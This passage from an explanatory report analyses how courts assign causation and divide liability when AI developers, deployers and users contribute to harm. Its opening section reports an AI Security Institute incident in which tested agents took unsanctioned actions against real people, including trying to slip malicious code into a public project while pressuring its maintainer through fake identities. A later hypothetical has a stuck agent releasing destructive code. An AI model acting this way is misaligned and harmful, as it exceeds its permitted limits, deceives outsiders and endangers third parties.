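Responsibility was more spread out in a second incident that July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well advanced models from several developers could solve cybersecurity challenges. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who maintained it to approve the code.

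The developers had supplied the models. AISI was both deployer and user. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters, which had been common practice in such tests. AISI also made mistakes. In some runs it set up the task wrongly, so that success within the rules looked impossible to the agent. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time.

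No real-world harm came to light. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. It concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) said that failures of alignment, meaning the models' failure to respect the limits given to them, also contributed. Both explanations are plausible. Most runs went as intended under the same permissive conditions, so the conditions alone were not enough. But an agent without internet access could not have reached the maintainer, whatever its goals. If the maintainer had approved the code, that would have been the last of several failures,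 and the maintainer would have been the kind of person Elish found people tend to blame.

### The PHP flaws

A case in October 2026 involved more organisations. Two serious flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, were found in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws could have let attackers take over servers.

One group of researchers noticed several worrying bugs in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, as Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security*. A second group, at a company called Calif, showed in 2026, with some help from AI, that attackers could exploit them, and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The maintainers had therefore had about two years to act. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, stresses that only a small team knew. A small team with many bugs to fix may well be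 acting reasonably when it leaves a seemingly harmless one alone, even though that choice looks much worse in hindsight.

Word of the flaws then leaked before the fix was ready, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attack came on October 17, four days before the maintainers released the fix, and that mass attempts began soon after the release. The leak may have helped the first attacker, or someone could have found the flaws independently, as researchers had in 2024.

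Site owners also contributed, because a fix only works once it is installed. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Some operators spent the day of the release finding out whether they used PHP at all and whether the fix had reached them, as InfoQ describes in *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

Whittaker concluded on October 30 that the feared wave of mass hacks had largely been averted. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by October 22, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Ferreira's headline describes the exploit as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with these reports.

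Much of the disruption came from precautions. Some Japanese banks went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. If a bank customer couldn't make a payment that day, the finders, leakers, maintainers, attackers and the bank all helped cause the loss, even though the bank's decision to go offline may have been sensible. Similarly, in the Flash Crash, firms harmed the market by withdrawing from it to protect themselves.

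A successful mass attack would have raised a further difficulty, because the maintainers and anyone who leaked the news could have contributed to the losses at every site, while an owner who put off installing the fix might have contributed only to the losses at its own site.

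## How do courts decide who caused a harm that others also caused?

To decide whether a defendant's wrongful act was a factual cause of a harm, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works for most accidents, including many with several contributors. But it fails when two causes were each enough to do all the damage, and it prevents victims from recovering compensation when they can't tell which of several parties hurt them. Judges and scholars have developed other rules for those situations, mostly in lawsuits about fires, medicines and asbestos.

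### The but-for test

CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American torts textbook, explains the test as removing the breach of due care and asking whether the injuries would have been any different. The court removes only the careless part of the conduct. If a speeding driver hits a child who has run into the road, the court asks whether the child would still have been hit if the driver had kept to the speed limit, not if the driver had stayed at home.

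The plaintiff only has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the careless act. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), an asbestos case, Lord Phillips accepted that under this standard some defendants pay for harm they did not cause and others avoid paying for harm they did cause.

The but-for test's best-known failure is in *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case. A fire from a railway's locomotive merged with another fire, and together they destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so on a strict reading of the test neither caused the loss, but the court still held the railway liable.

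Some courts are less flexible. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a criminal case, the US Supreme Court required but-for causation to lengthen a heroin dealer's sentence for the death of a customer who had also taken several other drugs. Many other courts ask whether the defendant's act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this phrase labels a conclusion without explaining how to reach it. They also reject the popular fix of describing the harm in more detail. If the harm is "destruction by two fires", each fire was necessary for it. But the same method makes a victim's hat a cause of death if the harm is described as the death of a person in a hat.

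### The NESS test

Wright and Puppe, both law professors, favour the NESS test, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré published an early version in 1959, and Wright extended and named it in 1985. Puppe had been developing much the same idea in German since 1980, and for many years neither knew of the other's work. The test is:

> An act or condition was a cause of a result if and only if it was one of a set of actual conditions that together were enough for the result and would not have been enough without it.

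For the railway's fire, the test starts with a set of conditions that leaves out the other fire but was still enough to burn the property: the railway's fire, the wind, dry fuel along the way, oxygen, and property to burn. Without the railway's fire, the remaining conditions are not enough, so the railway's fire was a cause. The same steps show that the other fire was also a cause. A hat fails the test because any sufficient set that includes it would still be sufficient without it.

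Because the NESS test counts only actual conditions, the second fire would not be a cause if the first had burned everything before it arrived. The second fire needed property that was still standing, and none was left. AI developers are likely to make the excuse that a criminal who used their model could have used a rival's instead. That excuse might succeed under a literal but-for test, but it fails under the NESS test because the rival's model played no actual part in the harm.

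The test also covers harms that need many small contributions. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, 26 mills discharged waste into a creek. No single mill released enough to matter, but the combined stench ruined the plaintiff's property, and the court treated every mill as a cause. If 15 discharges would have been enough, the test gives the same result, because each of the 26 mills forms a sufficient set with any 14 others, and that set would fall short without it.

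Wright and Puppe disagree about unequal contributions. For example, two AI agents might flood a hospital's computers with requests, one sending 20 million and the other 10 million, when 20 million is enough to make the computers fail. The larger flood was a cause because it was enough by itself. Wright would count the smaller one too, because it forms a sufficient set with half of the larger one. Puppe won't split the larger flood this way, so she would not count the smaller one on this ground.

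Wright (2021) reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept the NESS test and that courts increasingly do once they know about it. Wright is the test's leading advocate, so his assessment may be a little optimistic. The third Restatement of torts, an influential summary of American law, explains the idea in its comments but leaves it out of the rule.

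### Who caused the $9 billion loss?

In the invented case, where the destructive code went out by two routes at once, the two tests give different answers:

| Contributor | But-for cause? | NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, whose model had the flaw | Yes. Without the flaw there would have been no destructive code | Yes |
| Deployer, who left the check off | No. The code would still have gone out through the user's connection | Yes |
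| User, who added the connection | No. The code would still have gone out through the deployer's service | Yes |

For the deployer, the set of conditions sufficient to cause the harm contains the flaw, the stuck agent, the missing check and the vulnerable machines, but not the user's connection. Had the check been in place, the other conditions in this set would not have been enough. The user's set contains the extra connection instead of the missing check. The flaw is necessary to both sets.

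The but-for test gives a result that is hard to defend. The deployer and the user each broke a rule, but each escapes liability because the other's breach would have caused the harm anyway. That leaves only the developer, who may have done nothing wrong. Courts would probably not accept this. *Attribution of Liability* (Faure, 2016) describes two factories that each release enough poison to kill all the fish in a river, and cites comparative research in which every legal system studied holds both factories liable.

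The deployer would have a better defence if the second route had opened through nobody's fault, such as a freak failure at an internet provider. Courts often excuse a defendant when an innocent cause would almost certainly have done the same damage anyway. Wright and Puppe regard this as a limit on responsibility, because the deployer's lapse would still have been a cause.

The flaw was a cause under either test, but a negligence claim requires that the developer's *carelessness* was a cause too. If the developer skimped on testing but reasonable testing would also have missed the flaw, the carelessness made no difference.

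Causation is harder to decide when one party supplies a broken safeguard and another never turns it on. In an Alabama case from 1928, a car rental company had failed to repair a car's brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The court held that the company's failure was therefore not a cause of the collision. On that reasoning, a deployer who leaves a developer's filter off can't escape liability by proving that the filter was useless, and the developer is not liable for the useless filter. Critics have pointed out that the NESS test seems to support either result in such cases. Wright answers that somebody has to try a safeguard before its quality can matter, so the failure to try it comes first. His answer fits most court decisions, but it lets the maker of a worthless safeguard escape liability because someone else was careless.

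### Two hunters

In the examples so far, everyone knew what each contributor did. The California Supreme Court's *Summers v. Tice* (1948) is the leading American case on what to do when nobody knows. Charles Summers went quail hunting with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson in November 1945. Both men carelessly fired in his direction, and birdshot hit him in the right eye and the lip. Nobody could tell whose gun had injured his eye. The ordinary rule required Summers to show that a particular man had more likely than not caused the injury. The chance was only 50% for each, so under that rule he would have lost against both.

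The court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable. This rule, called alternative liability, applies only if all the defendants were careless and, as FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary* explains, no one else could have caused the injury. Faure reports that most legal systems would hold all the hunters liable in such a case, though this is in doubt in Italy and South Africa.

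The rule would suit a case in which two vendors carelessly gave their AI agents too much access to a company's network, and both agents were there on the night the company's records disappeared. It would not suit an attack by an unidentified model well, because most of the developers whose models could have written the malicious code had nothing to do with writing it, whereas both hunters had fired at Summers. The victim would also have to rule out everyone else, which is nearly impossible once developers publish the weights of capable models and strangers modify them.

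One justification for the rule is that defendants usually know more than the victim about what happened. This wasn't true of the two hunters, but it would often be true of AI companies that keep logs of what their models do. Shifting the burden of proof would give them a strong reason to keep and produce those logs. But a developer that has published its model's weights has no logs of what other people do with them.

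### Market share liability

Alternative liability does not help when there are 200 possible culprits and many have gone out of business. This happened with DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Years later, some daughters of women who had taken it developed cancers of the reproductive tract. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and few of the daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken.

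In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman whose mother had taken DES while pregnant sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each maker was liable for a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It used shares of the national market, and a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy was liable even if it could prove that the plaintiff's mother hadn't taken its pills.

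Making a company pay even people it certainly did not injure can keep its total payments in line with the harm it caused, though it looks unjust. Suppose DES injured 1,000 people, each lost $1 million, and one company sold 10% of the pills. That company probably injured about 100 people, causing about $100 million of harm. If it pays 10% of everyone's loss, it pays $100 million. If it avoids paying in 300 cases by proving that its pills were not involved, and still pays only 10% in the other 700, it pays $70 million, which is less than the harm it caused.

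This rule only works if every unit sold was equally dangerous, so courts require the products to be interchangeable. They also require that the victim isn't to blame for the missing evidence. Most courts have refused to extend the rule beyond DES. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, rejected it for lead paint because the paints contained lead compounds that differed in toxicity.

Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that the rule would suit AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some harms will appear only years later. Lior adds that the rule would encourage companies to track the AI products they distribute.

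The argument about similarity is the weakest. Two chatbots may rest on the same kind of mathematics and still differ greatly in how readily they help a criminal. If courts ignored this, a developer with strong safeguards would pay for attacks that a careless competitor's model had made possible. It's also unclear how to measure market share, since a company's share of subscribers may have little to do with its share of dangerous uses. And the DES arithmetic relies on errors averaging out over many victims. After a single $9 billion catastrophe, a company with 10% of the market would owe $900 million, even though there might be a 90% chance that it played no part.

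Lior doesn't discuss a closer match. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many cloud companies may run identical copies. If one of those copies caused the damage and nobody could tell which company had been running it, the copies would be interchangeable, and one could measure each company's share of use. The victims would still have to show why the companies should be liable for running the model at all.

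### Asbestos and the risk of harm

British courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that is almost always caused by asbestos and typically appears decades after exposure. Many victims had breathed asbestos dust in several jobs, and nobody could tell which employer's dust had started the disease.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the victims. An employer was liable if it had carelessly exposed a worker to asbestos and so materially increased the worker's risk of cancer, even without proof that its dust had caused the disease. Lord Bingham limited the rule to cases in which every employer had been careless, asbestos at work was the only plausible cause, and scientists could not determine whose dust was responsible. He admitted that this might be unjust to an employer but thought it worse to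 leave the worker with nothing.

The House of Lords then had to decide how much each employer owed. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), one victim had worked with asbestos for a company that was now insolvent, for the defendant, and then while self-employed, when he failed to take proper precautions. The judges extended *Fairchild* to cover him but made each employer liable only for its share of the risk. Families therefore lost whatever share an insolvent employer should have paid. Less than three months later, Parliament reversed this limit on liability for mesothelioma in the Compensation Act 2006, which makes every responsible employer liable for the whole loss.

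The special rule can make an employer liable for all of a harm it probably did not cause. In *Sienkiewicz*, asbestos dust from a factory had raised Enid Costello's risk of cancer by only 18% over the risk from asbestos in the ordinary air, from 24 to about 28 cases per million. The chance that the factory's dust had caused her cancer was therefore roughly 15%, but her employer was liable for the full harm. Lord Phillips also pointed out that if judges can estimate each employer's share of the risk well enough to divide the damages, they can also work out whether a given employer was more likely than not the cause. It is then not obvious why they need a special rule.

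The courts have kept the exception narrow. In an earlier case, *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a premature baby went blind, and the hospital's mistake of giving too much oxygen was only one of five possible causes. The family could not win just by showing that the mistake had increased the risk. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann explained that the exception applies only if the competing causes work in the same way.

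An AI case might meet these conditions if two firms had each carelessly trained the same model further on contaminated data, the model later did something destructive, and no researcher could determine whose data caused it. The uncertainty would come from the limits of science, as it did with asbestos. *Fairchild* would be a much weaker precedent if the uncertainty came only from a failure to keep records. Because the 2006 Act covers only mesothelioma, a British court that extended *Fairchild* to AI would presumably follow *Barker* and hold each firm liable only for its share of the risk.

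### A very small share of a very large harm

In *Lliuya v. RWE*, the defendant's identity was never in doubt, but its contribution was tiny. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He argued that climate change was melting glaciers above the town of Huaraz and that a swollen lake might burst and flood his home. He wanted RWE to pay a share of the cost of protecting his home equal to its share of the world's emissions. He first estimated that share at 0.47% and later at 0.38%, which came to roughly €17,000, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. The 0.38% is a share of industrial carbon dioxide emissions; RWE's share of all carbon dioxide emissions was just under 0.24%, according to Slaughter and May's *German court dismisses landmark climate case against energy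 company*.

The first court dismissed the claim in 2016. Ashurst reports that it found no causation because the danger would remain even without RWE's emissions. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm disagreed in May 2025 and held that, on Lliuya's account, RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the danger. Both courts applied a but-for test. They probably differed because flood risk can be seen either as something that exists or doesn't, or as something that grows a little with each ton of carbon dioxide. On the second view, removing even 0.38% of the emissions reduces the risk slightly.

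RWE also argued that its share was too small to matter. The Hamm court replied that the share should be compared with those of other contributors, and by that standard RWE's is large. One study ranks it 42nd among the world's biggest emitters. The court added that a company of RWE's size could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, and that government permits for its power plants were no defence.

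Lliuya still lost, because he couldn't show that his house was in enough danger. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at about 1%. Lliuya's side wanted to multiply this by two to four to allow for further warming, but the court said the result would still be below 5%, which was too low. The court therefore didn't need its remarks about causation to decide the case, and Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) notes that they don't bind other courts. The judges refused permission for a further appeal, though CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that Lliuya could challenge that refusal.

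The reasoning in Lliuya's case could in principle apply to an AI company whose products contributed slightly to a widespread harm. But carbon dioxide is unusually easy to count because a ton has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. That is why Vermont and New York can also use emissions to bill fossil fuel companies under their climate superfund laws. No comparable unit exists for measuring an AI company's contribution to a harm. Lliuya also relied on a German law that protects property even from lawful activities, whereas an American suing for negligence would have to prove carelessness.

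### Foreseeability

For liability, a factual cause must also be a legal cause. Courts ask whether the conduct was careless because it risked that kind of harm. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to test whether a model can help make biological weapons, and the model then ruins some factory equipment. The tests were meant to prevent a different danger, so skipping them is a poor basis for a claim about the equipment, even if running them would by chance have revealed the flaw.

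The answer often depends on how broadly one describes the harm. In the $9 billion case, few people could have predicted that a stuck agent would write this particular code, but many have predicted that AI systems will do serious damage in pursuit of goals nobody gave them. Lior thinks courts should use the broad description, because companies know about the general problem and sell the technology anyway. The third Restatement leaves the choice to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

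If the harm is described broadly enough, though, every AI accident is foreseeable, and the requirement excludes nothing. A description in between seems fairer, such as "an agent that can't finish its task attacks other people's computers". A developer might have called that far-fetched a few years ago, but doing so would be much harder after July 2026, when agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test acted against outsiders.

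An AI agent's independence also makes it harder to decide who caused a harm. In an example from *Operational Agency*, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user can say the request was innocent and general, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool. The paper proposes that courts trace the harm back to human decisions by drawing a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems affected one another. The graph would help to organise the evidence, but a court would still have to decide which links were close enough to justify liability.

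The later carelessness of other people usually doesn't free an earlier wrongdoer from liability, because carelessness is common and easy to foresee. The developer in the $9 billion case required its deployers to run a check, so it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a deployer failing to run it.

### When a criminal uses the model

Deliberate wrongdoing by a later party is more likely than carelessness to break the chain of causation. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railroad carelessly spilled gasoline in a street, and a man struck a match that set off an explosion. The court took the traditional view that the railroad would be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to cause the explosion. Under the 1965 Restatement, however, a crime doesn't relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the things that makes the defendant's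 conduct careless. For example, a hotel that hands out a guest's room key to strangers can't escape liability by blaming the thief.

The US Supreme Court has recently ruled unanimously for companies accused of helping others cause harm in two cases, but these decisions may not settle the matter for technology companies. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers.

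Both decisions concern aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong. The Court found that the technology companies had not consciously taken part in the attack, and that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the gun makers knowingly took part in illegal sales. A negligence claim against an AI developer does not require such knowledge. In the gun case, the Court also left open whether the makers' conduct was a legal cause of the violence. Still, the Court showed some reluctance in *Taamneh* to hold a company responsible for what a few customers do with a service it offers to everyone, and judges may be similarly reluctant in negligence cases.

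Courts have good reasons to treat a malicious user's act as breaking the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. Hart and Honoré thought that a person's free and deliberate choice to exploit a situation normally makes the result that person's doing. Makers of kitchen knives and phones don't pay for the crimes people commit with their products. Developers also can't easily tell a criminal from a defender, as Hugging Face found when safety filters blocked its requests. If developers were liable for every crime committed with their models, they might refuse a lot of legitimate work or stop publishing weights.

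On the other side, many AI safeguards are meant to prevent misuse. If a reasonable developer would have installed a filter to stop people from building cyberweapons, it makes little sense to excuse a developer that left it out on the grounds that someone then built such a weapon. A developer that runs its own model can also monitor customers and cut them off, which a knife maker can't. The criminal may never be identified, and will rarely be able to pay for a catastrophe. Both can be legal causes of the same harm, so holding the developer liable doesn't mean excusing the criminal. How they would split the damages is a separate question.

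The arguments against letting a user's crime break the chain of causation are stronger in negligence cases. A developer that took reasonable precautions against misuse wins before the court gets to legal cause, so there is much less reason to fear punishing responsible companies. Under strict liability, reasonable precautions are no defense, so the rule about criminal users would largely decide whether a careful developer pays for attacks it did its best to prevent.

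## How is the bill divided among several liable parties?

When a court holds several parties liable for one indivisible harm, it must also decide how much the victim can collect from each. Suppose a jury values a loss at $100,000 and finds one company 70% at fault and another 30%. Under several liability, the victim can collect $70,000 from the first company and $30,000 from the second. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from either company, though not from both. If the second company pays it all, it can recover $70,000 from the first through a claim for contribution.

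If both companies can pay, the choice of rule doesn't change how much each ends up paying. If the first company is bankrupt, the victim gets only $30,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the victim still gets $100,000, but the second company's claim for contribution is worthless, so it bears the whole loss even though it was only 30% at fault.

Justia's *Restricting or Eliminating Joint-and-Several Liability* notes that several liability forces plaintiffs to sue everyone from whom they hope to collect. Under joint and several liability, they can sue only the richest defendant and leave it to seek contributions from the others.

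Supporters of joint and several liability argue that when one wrongdoer is bankrupt, the other wrongdoers should bear the loss rather than the victim. Critics reply that the rule encourages plaintiffs to search for a rich defendant with a trivial share of the fault. The victim of an uninsured drunk driver, for example, might sue the state highway department over a defect in the road, hoping that a finding of 1% or 2% fault will make the department pay all the damages.

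When there are three or more parties and one is bankrupt, courts may also have to divide its share among the others. In a 1983 California case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, two solvent parties had shares of 10% and 40%, and the third could not pay its 50%. The court divided the shortfall in proportion to fault rather than equally, so the two solvent parties paid 20% and 80% of the total. In another California case that year, the victim was 20% at fault and a solvent defendant 10%, so the victim had to absorb two-thirds of the shortfall.

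### Rules with a threshold

Many US states have abolished or limited joint and several liability. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant who is more than 50% at fault, and Pennsylvania sets the threshold at 60%. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills but uses several liability for pain and suffering. Nevada and Oregon mostly use several liability but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

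| Rule | Who bears the share of a party that can't pay |
|---|---|
| Several liability | The victim |
| Joint and several liability | The other liable parties |
| Joint and several liability above a threshold | Any solvent party above the threshold, or the victim if there is none |
| Reallocation in proportion to fault | Everyone else at fault, sometimes including the victim |

States also differ in how they treat a victim's own fault. Under comparative negligence, a victim who was 20% at fault loses 20% of the compensation. Some states add a bar, so a victim who was 50% at fault gets nothing. A few keep the old rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault can defeat the claim.

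Under a threshold rule, one percentage point of fault can greatly change what a party owes. In a state with a 51% threshold, a deployer that was 50% at fault for a $9 billion loss owes at most $4.5 billion, but at 51% it could owe all $9 billion. How a court groups the parties can matter just as much. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. Neither figure reached the state's 60% threshold, but the court added them because the employer was responsible for its employee's conduct, and the total of 64% made the employer liable for the whole loss.

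### Deepwater Horizon

Judges and juries usually set these percentages without a formula. In April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous oil spill. BP controlled the well, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton cemented the well and helped monitor it. After a trial without a jury, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) found BP 67% at fault, Transocean 30% and Halliburton 3%. It found that BP had been reckless and the other two companies negligent.

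Under the precedents Barbier followed, a judge has to consider how serious each party's mistakes were and what part each played in the accident, not just how many there were. Transocean made many mistakes. Its crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed the danger, reacted wrongly when the well began to flow, and failed to steer the oil and gas overboard. The company had also neglected the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency.

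Barbier still gave Transocean less than half of BP's share, because BP had contributed to most of these failures. BP had told the crew to run the pressure test in a way they didn't normally use, and a cost-saving decision by BP had caused a false reading. BP also had time to think about its choices, while Transocean's crew had to respond quickly to an emergency that BP had set in motion.

Halliburton's 3% was for a fairly small lapse in monitoring the well. Barbier described its conduct over the cement as egregious and noted that the company had destroyed computer simulations after the accident. But he assigned no fault for the unstable cement because he found that it hadn't caused the blowout.

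The percentages also didn't determine who would finally pay, because BP had promised in its contracts to cover some of its contractors' liabilities. Barbier held that BP had to keep those promises. For example, Transocean was liable to the government for the cost of removing the oil but could pass that cost on to BP.

BP immediately announced that it would appeal, according to Lewis Brisbois' *BP Bears Brunt of Liability for Macondo Spill and Accompanying Statutory Liability* (2014). Houma Times (2014) reported that Halliburton settled for $1.1 billion the same month. BP later settled with the federal government and five Gulf states for about $20 billion, and Barbier approved that agreement in 2016.

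### *Benavides v. Tesla*

*Benavides v. Tesla* is closer to an AI case, because the jury had to divide fault between a person and the maker of an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

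In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, 2025). The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla owed only its third of that amount, roughly $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore has to pay nearly three-quarters of the $329 million total, even though the jury found it only one-third responsible.

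*Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* explains that McGee had already settled, so he wasn't a party to the trial that assigned him most of the fault. His share of the damages came to about $86 million, and the plaintiffs couldn't collect any of it from Tesla. Several liability therefore gives a defendant a strong reason to blame someone who isn't in court to dispute it. An AI developer could likewise blame a user who has disappeared or has no money.

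Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would be about $128 million if the court based it on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

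Business groups supporting Tesla argue that it shouldn't be liable at all. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and contends that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot would work, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. If the appeals court agrees with the business groups, Tesla's share will fall from 33% to zero, because a party that isn't legally liable pays none of the bill.

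### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, published a method for dividing the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. It can also divide a loss. The calculation adds the contributors one at a time, each doing what it did in real life, and records how much each one increases the loss. That increase depends on who was added earlier, so each contributor pays its average increase over all possible orders.

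Written as a formula, the share of contributor *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, S is a group of them that doesn't include *i*, and |S| is the number of members in that group. The loss that would have happened if only the members of S had acted as they did is v(S). The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before *i*. The second is the loss that *i* adds at that point.

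In the $9 billion case, the loss happens if the model has the flaw and at least one of the two routes is open. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Developer adds | Deployer adds | User adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, deployer, user | 0 | $9 billion | 0 |
| Developer, user, deployer | 0 | 0 | $9 billion |
| Deployer, developer, user | $9 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer, user, developer | $9 billion | 0 | 0 |
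| User, developer, deployer | $9 billion | 0 | 0 |
| User, deployer, developer | $9 billion | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **$6 billion** | **$1.5 billion** | **$1.5 billion** |

The developer's share is the largest because the loss could not happen without the flaw, but it could still happen if either the deployer or the user were absent.

The method avoids the arithmetic problems that come from removing one contributor at a time. If two companies cause a $9 billion loss, it assigns each of them $4.5 billion, whether each was necessary for the loss or each was sufficient. Removing one at a time would assign each company $9 billion in the first case and nothing in the second.

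Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give a deeper reason for using the Shapley value. They want any division of blame to meet three conditions. The shares should add up to the total. Swapping the parties' names should make no difference. And if a party adds at least as much to every possible group in one scenario as in another, its share in the first should be at least as large. A 1985 proof shows that the Shapley value is the only method that meets all three.

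Not everyone accepts the first condition. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which nobody can divide among the ingredients. But a court has to divide the loss, assigning every dollar to somebody, even if only to the victim.

In 2016, Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to lawsuits. They studied accidents in which several wrongdoers act in sequence and the damage each one does depends on what the earlier ones did. According to Friedenberg and Halpern, Ferey and Dehez found that their results fit well with some earlier court decisions and legal scholarship.

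### What the formula leaves out

Fault and knowledge do not affect the calculation for the $9 billion case. The developer's share is $6 billion whether it skipped its safety tests or ran the best tests in the industry. The deployer's share is $1.5 billion whether it forgot to turn on the check or deliberately left it off to save money. Barbier, by contrast, relied heavily on how bad each company's choices were and how much time it had to make them.

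In a negligence case, a court would first have to exclude anyone who had taken reasonable care. If the developer had been careful, the court would treat the flaw as a background condition. The deployer and the user would then owe $4.5 billion each, three times as much as before, though neither had done anything different.

The shares also depend on how many firms one counts. Suppose the deployer's service ran through a second company, and a check by either company would have stopped the code on that route. With four contributors, the developer's share falls to $5.25 billion, and the deployer and the second company owe $750 million each. The user's share rises by $750 million, to $2.25 billion, because of how two other firms arranged their business.

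The numbers that go into the formula can also be very hard to find. Someone has to estimate the loss for every possible group of contributors, and 20 contributors can form more than a million groups. For an event like the Flash Crash, that would mean estimating how far prices would have fallen with each combination of traders missing.

Friedenberg and Halpern do account for knowledge and cost. They start from how much a group could have lowered the chance of a bad outcome, given what someone believed at the time, and then reduce the blame if acting differently would have been costly. In one of their examples, a seven-member committee rejects a bill that everyone wanted to pass. A member who voted no has a blame score of 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units, and 0.120 if it would have cost 500.

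This is closer to how people think about blame, but someone has to decide whose beliefs to use, how burdensome each alternative would have been, and how much weight to give that burden. Friedenberg and Halpern also acknowledge that their definitions leave out how far a person departed from legal norms, which is central to negligence.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the method to situations where chance plays a part. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and they crash because neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would still have failed to stop 20% of the time. The second would have failed to stop 60% of the time. The chance of a crash is therefore:

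| What the cars do | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither brakes | 100% |
| Only the second car brakes | 60% |
| Only the first car brakes | 20% |
| Both brake | 12% |

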